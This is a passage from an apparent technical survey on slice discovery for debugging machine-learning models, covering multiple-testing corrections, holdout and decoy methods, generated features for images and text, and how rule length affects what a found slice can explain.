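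Both methods require the total number of tests in advance. Slice Finder doesn't have this number, so it uses *α‐investing* (Foster and Stine, 2008), a method designed for tests that arrive one at a time. The program starts with a budget, called wealth, which limits the significance level a it can choose for each test. If the slice is significant at that level, the wealth grows by a fixed amount. Otherwise, it falls by a/(1 − a).

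The table shows this applied to the same eight slices. The starting wealth and the reward are both 0.05, and the program risks half its wealth on each test.

| Slice | Wealth before | Level | p-value | Result | Wealth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.024 | 0.001 | Pass | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.048 | 0.014 | Pass | 0.150 |
| 3 | 0.150 | 0.070 | 0.20 | Fail | 0.075 |
| 4 | 0.075 | 0.036 | 0.017 | Pass | 0.125 |
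| 5 | 0.125 | 0.059 | 0.60 | Fail | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.063 | 0.030 | 0.04 | Fail | 0.031 |
| 7 | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.35 | Fail | 0.016 |
| 8 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.80 | Fail | 0.008 |

The same three slices pass as with Benjamini–Hochberg, but here the order matters. If the program tested the slices in reverse, none would pass, because the early failures would use up nearly all the wealth.

Slice Finder tests large slices first and risks all its wealth on each test, a policy called "Best-foot-forward". Chung and colleagues chose it because they expect most real weaknesses to come early. In the example, the first two slices would pass and the third would fail, leaving no wealth to test the fourth.

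α-investing limits the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of all discoveries. Foster and Stine acknowledge that this is a weaker guarantee than the false discovery rate. Suppose half of all searches return a single slice, which is false, and the other half return nine real ones. Only 10% of the slices are false across all the searches, but the average search has a false share of 50%. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017) later showed how to detect more real effects by giving a larger reward for each discovery.

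### How well Slice Finder's screening works

Chung and colleagues compared the three methods on the census data at significance levels up to 0.01. α-investing and Benjamini–Hochberg found more of the weak slices than Bonferroni but also made more false discoveries. α-investing was slightly more accurate overall than the other two.

Their description of these results contains errors. They compare Benjamini–Hochberg with itself in one sentence, where they evidently mean Bonferroni. In another, they report a high false discovery rate for Bonferroni, which contradicts the first sentence and would be surprising for the strictest of the three methods. They also don't explain how they decided which census slices were truly weak, so the comparison provides little evidence for choosing one method over another. They consider it more important that α-investing works while a user is still exploring.

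A bigger problem is that Slice Finder tests only slices whose effect size has already reached the threshold T on the same data, and it spends no wealth on the others. α-investing assumes that a slice with no real weakness has at most a 5% chance of passing a test at the 5% level, and this selection breaks that assumption. Suppose 1,000 slices of 20 people each have no real weakness, and T is 0.4. About 45 of them will reach T by chance, each with a p-value below roughly 0.045. Slice Finder would pass all 45 at the 5% level, gaining wealth each time. To keep α-investing's guarantee, it would have to count every slice it measures as a test or run the tests on separate data.

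### Minimum sizes and holdout sets

Sagadeeva and Boehm think such corrections are largely unnecessary. They argue that false discoveries are unlikely because SliceLine returns only a few top slices, each slice must be fairly large, and a person inspects the results with the help of statistical tests. Liu and colleagues object that SliceLine gives the user no measure of uncertainty.

Who is right depends on the settings. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of 3,200 cases. SliceLine's default minimum slice size is then 32 cases. Among 10,000 slices of that size with no real weakness, about eight would have an error rate above 30% by luck, so the minimum size isn't enough on its own. SliceLine's score offers much more protection when its weight α (unrelated to α-investing) is 0.95, because a slice of 32 cases then needs 20 errors to score above zero, which practically never happens by chance. With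 α at 0.99, the slice needs only seven errors, and about 4% of slices with no real weakness would have that many by luck.

Inspecting the slices is a weaker safeguard, because a developer can often think of a plausible reason why a model might fail on a group, whether or not it does. Statistical tests help only if they correct for all the slices the program searched, not just the few it returned.

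In Divisi, Sivaraman and colleagues split the data in two instead, because they consider p-value thresholds less suitable for open-ended exploration with several metrics. Divisi searches for slices in one part, the discovery set, and calculates the figures it shows the user from the other, the evaluation set. The figures are therefore free of the search's bias at first. But Divisi also uses the evaluation set when the user re-ranks the slices, so the new top-ranked slice may again look worse than it is.

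Zhao and colleagues warn that a holdout set doesn't remove the problem of many tests. If an analyst tests 25 patterns, none of them real, and requires each to pass at the 5% level in both halves of the data, the chance of at least one false discovery is still 6%. That is far lower than the 72% chance from testing each pattern once without a correction, but splitting the data reduces power, the chance of detecting a real effect. In their example, power falls from 99% with a test on all the data to 76% when the difference must be significant in both halves. A Bonferroni correction for 25 tests on all the data would do better, with a power of about 86% and a false discovery risk of at most 5%.

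A holdout set still gives an unbiased estimate of how bad a slice is, which a corrected p-value doesn't. If the developer also tests the slices on the holdout set, the correction needs to cover only the few that the search selected, not the thousands that the program measured.

### Decoys and language model errors

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, combine a holdout set with deliberately meaningless slices. Their procedure, JANUS, starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties of the test questions, such as whether the question is long. It doesn't search for new rules, although the list can include combinations of properties. It then works as follows:

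1. It splits the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set. For each property, it measures the error gap in the discovery set between questions with the property and questions without it.
2. It makes decoys by picking properties at random and shuffling their yes and no labels among the questions. A decoy covers as many questions as the original property but has nothing to do with the errors.
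3. It sets a minimum gap, using the decoys to estimate how many properties would reach it by chance. It chooses the lowest gap at which this number is at most 10% of the properties that actually reach it.
4. It checks the selected properties on the holdout set. It confirms a property only if the gap there has the same direction and is at least ten percentage points, with enough questions on both sides.

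Suppose six of ten properties reach a certain gap, and so do 12 of 200 decoys, or 6%. At that rate, we would expect 0.6 of the ten properties to reach the gap by chance. That is 10% of the six that did, so the gap is just acceptable.

Repantis and colleagues first tried this on 160 questions they had designed. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, had to find a renewal code in a document containing several tables. In some questions, one table linked the project directly to its code. In others, the model had to follow three lookups, from project to vendor to subsidiary to code. It got 102 questions right. JANUS confirmed six of the ten properties. The error rates in the table are for all 160 questions.

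| Property | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Gap in discovery set | Gap in holdout set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain | 65.0% | 7.5% | 67 points | 48 points |
| Long chain AND indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | 55 | 42 |
| Long chain AND indirect question AND confusing extra rows | 70.0% | 31.4% | 44 | 34 |
| Long chain AND confusing extra rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | 27 | 42 |
| Long chain AND tables flattened into running text | 57.5% | 29.2% | 27 | 30 |
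| Needed rows near the ends of the tables | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

Five of the six involve long chains, so Repantis and colleagues count them as one pattern. In several of the errors, the model returned the vendor or subsidiary instead of the code, which suggests that it had stopped partway along the chain. The researchers had deliberately made long chains difficult, so the result shows that JANUS can recover a large known effect. The result is also fairly stable. When they repeated the split 200 times, JANUS confirmed the long-chain property every time and the three-part combination 132 times.

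They then used samples from two public benchmarks. MuSiQue contains questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and the model got 84 of 150 right. LongBench v2 has multiple-choice questions about long documents, and the model got 56 of 115 right. JANUS confirmed none of the seven properties they tested on MuSiQue and none of the 41 on LongBench v2. SliceLine still returned slices with error rates of 55% to 57% on MuSiQue, where the overall error rate was 44%, and 85% to 93% on LongBench v2, where it was 51%.

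In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, 20 of 34 properties had an error-rate gap of at least ten points in the discovery set, but only one had a larger gap than 95% of the decoys. Questions whose documents were dense with names and similar phrases had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest in the discovery set, but the difference was only five points in the holdout set. The 36-point gap had a p-value of 0.008 on its own and 0.28 after the Benjamini–Hochberg adjustment for 34 properties. A low density of such phrases is one of the three conditions in the SliceLine rule with a 93% error rate.

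The decoys seem to add little. With the false discovery rate set at 10%, Benjamini–Hochberg selected the same six properties on the designed questions and none on either benchmark. It also raised fewer false alarms when Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so that any pattern was false by construction, and counted how often each method confirmed at least one. They also simulated a single real pattern to measure JANUS's power.

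| Questions | At least one false pattern, JANUS | At least one false pattern, Benjamini–Hochberg | JANUS confirms a real gap of 15 points | Real gap JANUS confirms about 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed | 3.3% | 1.4% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 2.6% | 1.6% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 8.5% | 1.4% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

Both methods used the holdout check here. Without it, JANUS's false alarm rate on LongBench v2 would have been 23%, partly because 100 decoys are too few for 41 properties. If no decoy reaches a certain gap, JANUS estimates that no property would reach it by chance either. In a separate run, using 1,000 decoys lowered the rate of false confirmations from 8.4% to 3.7%.

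Because of its low power, JANUS would usually miss a property that raised the error rate from 40% to 55%, so the model may well have weaknesses of that size on both benchmarks. SliceLine's slices could include some of them, but with 115 or 150 questions, neither program can determine whether the model has such weaknesses.

### Longer rules need much more data

Longer rules make it harder to tell real weaknesses from chance findings. There are more possible rules, so the model will look weak on more of them by chance, and each rule covers fewer examples, so its error rate is less certain.

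The LongBench v2 rule with three conditions shows how the two effects combine. Each condition splits the questions at a median, so if the conditions were unrelated, about 14 of the 115 questions would satisfy all three. Getting 13 of 14 wrong gives an error rate of 93%. A model that is wrong 51% of the time on every kind of question would do at least this badly by chance on about one such slice in 800. But even 20 yes-or-no properties allow 9,120 rules with three conditions, so about 11 of these slices would look this bad by chance.

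A rough calculation shows how much data a developer would need. Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of a slice and 10% of everything else, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference after a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level. As in Sivaraman and colleagues' example, the data has 100 features with two values each. The last column assumes that each condition halves the slice.

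| Longest rule searched | Rules to correct for | Examples needed in the slice | Examples needed in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 condition | 200 | 190 | 380 |
| 2 conditions | 20,000 | 290 | 1,200 |
| 3 conditions | 1.3 million | 380 | 3,000 |
| 5 conditions | 2.5 billion | 540 | 17,000 |

Going from one condition to five multiplies the number of rules by about 12 million, but the slice needs fewer than three times as many examples. Smaller slices add more to the size of the dataset required. If each condition halves the data, a rule with five conditions covers only 1/32 of it, compared with half for a rule with one. Many real conditions, such as "education = Doctorate", cover far less than half the data, so the dataset would have to be even larger.

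A developer with a few hundred test cases can therefore rarely confirm a long rule, even if it describes the failure exactly. It may be better to treat the rule as a guess and collect new cases that satisfy it. Testing one rule chosen beforehand requires no correction, and about 70 new cases from the slice would be enough to detect the same difference.

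## The features from which rules are built

A search can describe a weak group only by using the columns in its table. Suppose the census model does badly only on people with doctorates in certain fields. The table has no column for field of study, so the closest rule is "education = Doctorate", however many conditions the search tries. A weakness can also be hidden when a program groups a column's values, if it puts values where the model does badly together with values where it does well.

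### Cutting numbers into ranges

Like Chung and colleagues' lattice search, Divisi groups numerical values into ranges, because few people share the exact same value of a finely measured number. The results depend on where the ranges begin and end.

Suppose there are 10,000 people, 200 at each age from 20 to 69. A model is wrong on 30% of those aged 28 to 31 and on 10% of everyone else.

| Ranges | Slices containing the weak group | Error rate | Effect size |
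|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the weak ages | 28–31 | 30% | 0.52 |
| Five years, with a cut at 28 | 28–32 | 26% | 0.43 |
| Ten years, with a cut at 25 | 25–34 | 18% | 0.23 |
| Five years, with a cut at 30 | 25–29 and 30–34 | 18% each | 0.20 |
| Ten years, with a cut at 30 | 20–29 and 30–39 | 14% each | 0.09 |

In the last row, the cut at 30 splits the weak group in half and groups each half with four times as many people on whom the model does no worse than usual. Both slices therefore have error rates close to the overall rate of 11.6%. With a threshold of 0.4, Slice Finder would report a weakness only in the first two cases.

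Very narrow ranges, by contrast, split up a weak group. With a range for every year of age, the search would find four separate weak slices of 200 people, and adding a second condition to any of them would leave very few people. Incomes are even harder to divide because they bunch at the lower end. Ranges of equal width put most people in the first few, while ranges with equal numbers of people put everyone from the comfortable to the very rich in the last one. A developer can repeat the search with the cuts moved, but every new set adds slices that may look weak by chance.

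### Rare values and coded names

Slice Finder puts a feature's less common values into an "other values" bucket, which can also hide a group on which the model performs poorly. Suppose 1,000 of a lender's applicants come from countries in the bucket. The model is wrong on 30 of the 50 applicants from one small country and on 10% of everyone else. The bucket's error rate is then 12.5%, which gives an analyst little reason to examine its countries separately.

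A minimum slice size of 1% would have ruled out a slice of 50 people anyway. The bucket does more harm if the model fails in the same way on ten countries of that size. The bucket's error rate is then 35%, and the search may well report "country = other values". This rule is as short as possible, but the developer still doesn't know which countries to investigate. The rule may also cover different people next year, once some of those countries have enough applicants to leave the bucket. A column for region might have isolated the problem.

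Even a short rule is unreadable if it uses coded names, such as V14 in the credit card data. Yet in Slice Finder's ordering, a one-condition rule about V14 is as simple as "sex = male". Images have the same problem. A model receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, and a rule about the brightness of one pixel would mean no more to a reader than a rule about V14. A person or a program first has to supply meaningful features.

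### Generated tags for images

Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, use GPT, OpenAI's language model, to create features for images. They call each feature an attribute and its possible values tags. Their program works as follows:

1. GPT proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole. To help it, the program shows it pairs of images and asks how they differ. It also asks what could make the task difficult, such as details that blur the line between two similar classes.
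2. GPT lists the possible tags for each attribute, such as "yes" and "no" for "is partially occluded". It then looks at some of the images and adds any tags that are missing.
3. GPT gives every image one tag for each attribute.
4. A level-by-level search, similar to SliceLine's, measures the combinations of tags and skips those with fewer than ten images. It then drops any slice on which the model does better than on a slice with one condition fewer.

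Agreeing on the tags beforehand fixes a problem in HiBug, an earlier version. HiBug's tags for "age" included "young", "teens" and "12", so two photographs of 12-year-olds could end up in different slices.

Chen and colleagues tested HiBug2 on photographs of five kinds of bear, using rules with three conditions. They counted a slice as weak if the model's accuracy on it was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy. They found 1,086 weak slices for ResNet18, a fairly small image classifier, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP, which are both public models of images and text. ResNet18 tended to confuse white teddy bears that weren't holding anything with polar bears. BLIP often mistook black bears for sloth bears when the picture contained something man-made, such as a zoo fence. A developer listing features by hand would probably not have thought of fences.

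The slice counts overstate the number of separate problems, since many slices overlap and some may be due to chance. ResNet18 was right on 78% of images in a separate test. At that accuracy, a slice of ten images with no real weakness has about a 5% chance of scoring at least 20 points below the average.

Naming features in words also lets HiBug2 predict weaknesses that the data doesn't show. It takes a known weak slice and replaces one tag with the most similar tag for the same attribute. On slices predicted this way, performance was 7.6% lower than overall for classifying bears, 34.5% lower for locating people's joints, and 64.6% lower for detecting cars and pedestrians.

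GPT sometimes assigns the wrong tag. Chen and colleagues argue that a few such errors won't change a slice's average much, which is reasonable for common tags but not for rare ones. Suppose a tag truly applies to 100 of 10,000 images, and GPT is right 98% of the time, whether or not the tag applies. It will correctly tag 98 images and wrongly tag 198. If the model being debugged fails on half the images where the tag applies and on 10% of the others, the slice's error rate will be about 23% instead of 50%.

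Wrong tags can also mislead if they aren't random. GPT may have trouble tagging the same blurred images that the model gets wrong. If it tends to give those images a particular tag, that tag will appear to be associated with the model's errors even if the feature it describes is unrelated to them.

### Asking a language model to pick out texts

Sometimes a developer already suspects a weakness and needs to find all the examples that fit. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) looked at 20 popular text projects on ZenoHub, a website for sharing model evaluations. Nearly all the slices came from existing labels or from simple programs that measured features such as text length or checked whether a question began with "what".

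Simple programs are poor at identifying text by its meaning. When the researchers tried to find hotel reviews that discussed the hotel's location, searching for the word "location" found only 6% of them. A list of six words and phrases, including "walk" and "close to", found 65%, but the researchers had to read 30% of the reviews that discussed location to write the list.

Their own program, SemSlicer, uses language models instead. The user enters a criterion, such as "Muslim", and SemSlicer turns it into a question, "Is the text related to Muslim?" In one version, GPT-4 answers this question for eight sample texts, and SemSlicer includes those answers as examples in its instructions to a smaller model, Flan-T5. Flan-T5 then answers yes or no for every text in the dataset, and the texts with a "yes" form the slice. Each criterion in effect adds a yes-or-no column to the table. SemSlicer doesn't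 search for weak slices, so the user still has to guess where the model being debugged might fail.

Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices whose members were already known, from four datasets. They scored it by the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The best fully automatic version averaged 72%, and 76% when one of the researchers helped write the questions. Scores for the automatic version ranged from 97% for book reviews to 30% for online comments that mentioned men.

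Some of SemSlicer's apparent mistakes may have been the human annotators' errors. The researchers checked 40 comments that SemSlicer had included and the annotators hadn't, and judged that 24 of them belonged. The annotators had missed indirect references, such as "scripture" for Christians. The researchers were judging their own program, but the check shows how uncertain it can be which comments belong in a slice defined by meaning.

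SemSlicer was still accurate enough to find weaknesses. Models did significantly worse than average on seven of the 26 true slices and on SemSlicer's versions of the same seven. The one false alarm was a slice containing both hateful and harmless comments about gay people. The model was right on 70.6% of the true slice, slightly above its overall accuracy, but on only 63.8% of SemSlicer's version.

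The likely cause is that SemSlicer also included comments about trans people, on which the model was right only 53.3% of the time. If it had combined the two groups exactly, the slice's accuracy would have been about 63% and SemSlicer's score about 70%, almost the same as the reported figures. A developer following the rule "about gay people" would then have investigated the wrong group.

SemSlicer took about 13 minutes and $1.70 to apply one criterion to 6,000 comments, compared with an estimated $432 for human annotators. The low cost makes it practical to revise a criterion that turns out to be wrong. One researcher asked SemSlicer for texts about gender and got many that merely contained words like "she". These results made the researcher realize that the texts of interest were about imbalances of power. The researcher searched for those instead and mostly agreed with the resulting slices.

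### Word clusters

At that price, applying 5,000 criteria to 6,000 comments would cost about $8,500. Sivaraman and colleagues gave Divisi 5,000 features much more cheaply. Their data were prompts written to provoke harmful answers from language models, each with two responses labeled for safety. They clustered the words in the prompts by meaning, and each feature indicated whether a prompt contained any word from one cluster. One cluster included "phishing", "ddos" and "botnet", and another included "any", "some" and "few".

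Divisi found that both responses were unsafe for 84% of the prompts that had words from both the "enforcement, personnel" and "law, laws" clusters. These prompts were about evading the authorities. Among prompts that asked for people's addresses, 29% had one safe and one unsafe response, compared with 15.9% of all prompts.

Word clusters let a search find topics that nobody thought to list, but, like the search for "location", they can miss a prompt about hiding from the police if it uses none of the expected words. The developer also has to read some of the prompts to learn what they have in common, as Sivaraman and colleagues did, because the words alone don't show that the topic is evading the authorities.

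### Whole sentences instead of tags

Tags can fail to record how the objects in an image are related. The tags "bicycle", "partly hidden" and "person present" fit both a photograph in which a person hides part of a bicycle and one in which a tree hides part of it while a person stands nearby. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) instead tests whole descriptions, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person".

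Their program, which looks for weaknesses in models that locate objects in images, gets some of these descriptions by asking a language model what usually makes the task hard. It builds others from captions of objects in the dataset. A model of images and text then judges how well each object fits each description:

score = e^y / (e^y + e^n)

Here y and n are the model's internal scores for answering "yes" and "no". A result near 1 means the object almost certainly fits the description. The program considers only objects with a result above 0.5, and keeps a description if errors become more common as the result rises. This reduces the effect of doubtful matches, which a yes-or-no tag would count in full.

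The test for a rising error rate is fairly lenient because it uses the steepest rise in any stretch of the scores, and a stretch can contain as few as five objects. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter version that required a strong and statistically significant correlation, and it did about as well.

GH-ESD was compared with HiBug2 on a new benchmark. To build it, three computer vision researchers defined 21 ways object detectors fail, and annotators found the matching objects.

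| | GH-ESD | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slices returned | 102 | 3,666 |
| Returned slices that matched a known failure | 74% | 36% |
| Known failures found | 90% | 71% |
| Correct objects among the top ten for each failure | 73% | 63% |

The second and third rows probably overstate GH-ESD's advantage. The researchers had written the known failures as descriptions, which suits a program that produces descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether a slice matched, and GH-ESD had used the same language model to propose its slices. The last row relies on human annotators instead, and the difference there is smaller. Among the top five objects, GH-ESD scored 78% and HiBug2, using the same Gemini model, scored 77%.

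Descriptions like these also make rule length a poor guide to complexity. "Bicycle partially occluded by a person" would count as one condition, but it involves two objects and a relation between them. A database query can't check this condition, so developers rely on a scoring model, and switching models may change the slice.

### Concepts inside the model

A generated tag may correlate with a model's errors without describing anything the model uses. Konforti and colleagues avoid this problem by studying concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of concepts, such as a bird's size and wing color, and then use only those predictions to choose an answer.

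CB-SLICE changes each predicted concept, measures how much the model's answer changes, and keeps the most influential concepts. It then clusters the model's errors by their scores on these concepts, and describes each cluster by the concepts that most determine which errors belong to it.

In one test, the model had to tell land birds from water birds, and most of the training photographs showed each kind in its usual surroundings. One cluster contained land birds that the model had misclassified as water birds. A water background alone doesn't explain these errors, because the model was right on about 80% of land birds over water. CB-SLICE showed that the model had also wrongly predicted "medium size" for the birds in this cluster. About 94% of the birds labeled as medium-sized were water birds, so this mistake pushed the model toward the wrong answer. A rule that used only the type of bird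 and the background would have left out the size error.

In some clusters, the model predicts every important concept correctly but still gives the wrong answer, usually because that combination of concepts was rare in training. Fixed tags from another model can't separate these clusters from those caused by mispredicted concepts, because the tags don't show which concepts the model under test got wrong.

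On the bird photographs, 83% of the ten most typical members of CB-SLICE's best-matching clusters belonged to the known weak groups, compared with 25% for HiBug2 on the same model. But CB-SLICE works only with concept bottleneck models, and someone has to label the training images with all the relevant concepts. The bird data had 112 concepts, plus the backgrounds. If the list leaves out the concept behind a failure, CB-SLICE can't identify it.

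CB-SLICE also clusters only errors, so its clusters have no error rate. To find how often the model fails on medium-sized land birds over water, a developer would have to write that description as a rule and count the correct predictions it covers as well as the errors.

### Clustering first and naming afterwards

Domino, an earlier program, needs no list of features. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, start by turning each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. They use CLIP for photographs because it also produces embeddings for text, and it places a picture of a banana close to the word "banana". Domino then works in two steps:

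1. It clusters images that have similar embeddings, and also tend to have the same true label and the same prediction from the model under test.
2. It averages the embeddings in each cluster and subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class. It then chooses the phrase that best matches the result from a list of thousands.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with known weak groups, using photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. It identified the weak group in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its first choice of name was right in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on why the model was weak on the group, and the right name was among its top ten in 49% to 57%. As an example of how badly this kind of naming can go wrong, Chen and colleagues quote "a photo of setup by banana".

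Later programs cluster more accurately. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, search directly for high-loss images that are close neighbors of one another. On Domino's benchmark, 47% to 61% of the top ten images in their slices belonged to the known weak group, compared with 36% to 53% for Domino. The researchers point out that such benchmarks define the known groups by recorded attributes, so they can't measure whether a program finds failures that nobody recorded.

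Domino's main drawback is that it chooses a cluster's name only after giving each image a probability of belonging to each cluster. A cluster named "snow" may include images without snow, and many snowy images may be elsewhere, so the error rate in the cluster isn't the error rate on snowy images. Yang and colleagues cite a human study in which models that did badly on a cluster often did no worse than usual on all the images that fit its description.

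They suggest using the two kinds of program together. A developer could take "snow" from Domino as a guess, have a language model check every image for snow, then measure the error rate on all the images that have it.

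## What short and long rules can explain

A short rule can describe a failure badly even when the table contains every feature that matters. Suppose a lender tests a model on 10,000 loan applicants, of whom 20% are self-employed and 20% moved house in the past year. The two conditions are independent, so 400 applicants meet both. The model is wrong on 50% of those 400 and on 5% of everyone else.

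| Rule | People | Errors | Error rate | Error rate in counterpart | Effect size | SliceLine score, α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 280 | 14% | 5% | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| B | 2,000 | 280 | 14% | 5% | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| A AND B | 400 | 200 | 50% | 5% | 1.17 | 4.84 |

The model does worse on self-employed people overall, but 1,600 of the 2,000 get predictions as good as anyone else's. The rule "self-employed" doesn't distinguish them from the other 400.

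A small move of the slider that sets the effect size threshold T can change which problems Slice Finder reports. With T at 0.3, A and B both qualify, and the program never measures "A AND B" because it skips longer versions of a qualifying rule. The developer sees two large slices, each with a mild weakness. With T at 0.4, neither A nor B qualifies, so the program extends them and reports "A AND B", which has an error rate of 50%.

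SliceLine ranks the pair first at every setting where any of the three slices scores above zero. Because the counterparts all have the same error rate here, the formula makes the pair's score exactly six times A's, whatever the value of α.

The difference matters for repairs. If the lender asked staff to recheck everyone who meets A or B, they would review 3,600 applications and find 360 errors, or ten per 100. If they rechecked only the people who meet both, they would review 400 applications and find 200 errors, or 50 per 100.

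### Keeping or dropping the longer rule

Sagadeeva and Boehm object to Slice Finder's policy because dropping longer rules may hide the slices with the largest errors, as it does here with T at 0.3. The short rules also leave open what kind of failure the developer is dealing with. Compare the lender's model with a second one, for which self-employment and a recent move each add nine percentage points to the error rate:

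| | Neither (6,400 people) | A only (1,600) | B only (1,600) | Both (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model's error rate | 5% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Second model's error rate | 3.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% | 21.2% |

Both models are wrong on 14% of slice A, 14% of slice B and 6.8% of all applications. With T at 0.3, Slice Finder would produce the same report for both. The description "A" and "B" suits the second model, which has two separate weaknesses, but is misleading for the first.

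Longer rules can also be worth dropping. Suppose the lender's table has ten more conditions unrelated to the errors, such as "has a phone number on file", and each holds for 90% of people in every group. Adding one of them to "A AND B" gives a slice of 360 people with the same 50% error rate and a SliceLine score of 4.70, far above A's 0.81. Adding all ten still leaves a score of 2.5, so all 1,023 possible extensions of the pair would outrank A. The pseudocode in the SliceLine paper returns four slices by default. Here all four would describe the same failure, and three would include an irrelevant condition. Slice Finder with T at 0.4 would return the pair and none of its extensions.

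A developer could get most of the benefits of both short and long rules by keeping a longer rule only if its error rate is well above that of every shorter version. With a margin of ten percentage points, the developer would keep "A AND B" for the first model, since 50% is far above 14%, but drop it for the second, where the increase is only seven points. This test would always remove the meaningless extensions. HiBug2's weaker filter would keep an extension whose error rate is the same or slightly higher by chance.

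### Failures that one conjunction can't describe

Sivaraman and colleagues write that clear-cut, readable groups almost never capture a model's errors exactly. Some of the mismatch arises because the rules can only join conditions with AND.

**Either-or groups.** Suppose the model is wrong half the time on the 3,600 people who meet condition A, condition B or both. Describing this group takes two rules, "A" and "B". Each rule has only one condition, but the developer has to notice that they belong together, and a ranked list may put other slices between them. If the model instead fails on people who meet exactly one of the conditions, the two rules become "A AND not B" and "B AND not A".

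The number of rules and conditions needed grows quickly from there. In the earlier example with three yes-or-no features, the model did badly whenever an odd number of them were "yes". Describing that pattern takes one sentence in English but four rules of three conditions each. Yang and colleagues note that most subgroup discovery programs avoid OR because there are too many combinations of rules to search.

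**Exceptions.** Suppose the model is wrong on half of the self-employed people in every country except Norway. With a "not equal" condition, the rule is short: "self-employed AND country ≠ Norway". But Slice Finder's lattice search and SliceLine don't allow such conditions. If applicants come in equal numbers from 40 countries, these searches need 39 rules, one for each country except Norway. Each rule covers 50 people, which is below SliceLine's default minimum of 100 for a dataset this size.

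The program would report "self-employed" with an error rate of 48.9%, and readers couldn't tell from that figure that there was an exception. Yet the exception could be the best clue, for instance if Norwegian applicants fill in a different form. Exceptions with more conditions need more rules. "Self-employed, except for those who are both married and over 50" needs two rules, "self-employed AND not married" and "self-employed AND aged 50 or under".

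**Thresholds that depend on another feature.** Suppose the model fails when someone asks to borrow more than a year's income. Ordinary conditions compare each feature with a fixed number, so a rule such as "income below $50,000 AND loan above $50,000" captures only some of these people. It misses someone who earns $20,000 and wants $40,000. If incomes and loans are both spread evenly from zero to $100,000, and independent of each other, that rule covers half the weak group, and no other single rule of this kind does better without including people outside it. More rules at other thresholds fill in the gaps, and n well-placed rules cover n/(n + 1) of the group:

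| Rules | Conditions in total | Share of the weak group covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 6 | 75% |
| 9 | 18 | 90% |
| 99 | 198 | 99% |

A search that first cuts both features into ten equal ranges needs even more rules to reach 90%. It would take 45, such as "income from $10,000 to $20,000 AND loan from $50,000 to $60,000". A new column for the loan divided by income would replace all of these rules with one condition. A long list of similar rules with shifting thresholds can be a sign that such a column is missing.

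No number of rules is enough to explain a model's errors when their cause isn't in the data. Suppose the model does poorly on applicants with irregular incomes, which the table doesn't record. Of the 10,000 applicants, 500 have irregular incomes, and the model is wrong on half of them and on 5% of the others. The table does record four conditions, perhaps including "self-employed", that each hold for 80% of applicants with irregular incomes and 20% of the others. Within each group, the four conditions are independent of one another.

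| Conditions in the rule | People in the slice | Of whom have irregular incomes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,300 | 17% | 12.8% |
| 2 | 700 | 46% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 332 | 77% | 39.7% |
| 4 | 220 | 93% | 46.9% |

The four conditions are only signs of irregular income, and the longest rule leaves out 295 of the 500 people whose income is irregular. Each added condition does raise the error rate, which makes it look like part of the explanation. A longer rule can therefore match the errors more exactly without bringing the developer any closer to the cause.

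Sometimes the missing cause also keeps the failure from showing up as errors. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a model of pneumonia patients that had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. Doctors had treated patients with asthma more aggressively, so fewer of them died. The test data had the same pattern, so the model's predictions for these patients would have looked accurate. A search for slices with many errors would have missed the problem, which researchers discovered by inspecting the model.

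### How quickly and accurately people read rules

A longer rule may be worth having if people can still use it. Experiments have measured how quickly and accurately people use rules, and which rules they prefer. A rule that does well on one of these measures can do poorly on another. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, therefore distinguish a comprehensible rule, which people apply with few mistakes, from a plausible one, which people are likely to accept.

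Nearly all of these experiments used rules that predict something, such as "if the odor is foul, the mushroom is poisonous". Participants applied the rules to new cases or judged whether they were believable. A developer debugging a model rarely needs to apply a slice rule by hand, because a database query finds the matching cases. The developer needs a different skill, which is guessing why the model fails on those cases.

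Lage and colleagues ran the most careful test of complexity. They recruited 900 people online for six experiments and showed them sets of rules about what an alien likes to eat or which drugs would treat its symptoms. Participants answered three kinds of question:

- What should the alien get, given these facts about it?
- Is this particular recommendation right?
- Would the answer change if one of the facts were different?

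The researchers varied the number of lines from two to ten and the number of terms in each recommendation from two to five. They also varied how often the same features appeared and the number of recurring combinations of conditions, which they call cognitive chunks. The table shows how much longer people who answered correctly took with each addition.

| Addition | Medical version | Food version |
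|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One more term in each recommendation | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more recurring combination | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of a feature | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

Recurring combinations had a statistically significant effect in both versions, while repetition had no significant effect in either. For lines and terms, the paper's text reports significant effects only in the food version, but its results table gives significant p-values for the medical version instead.

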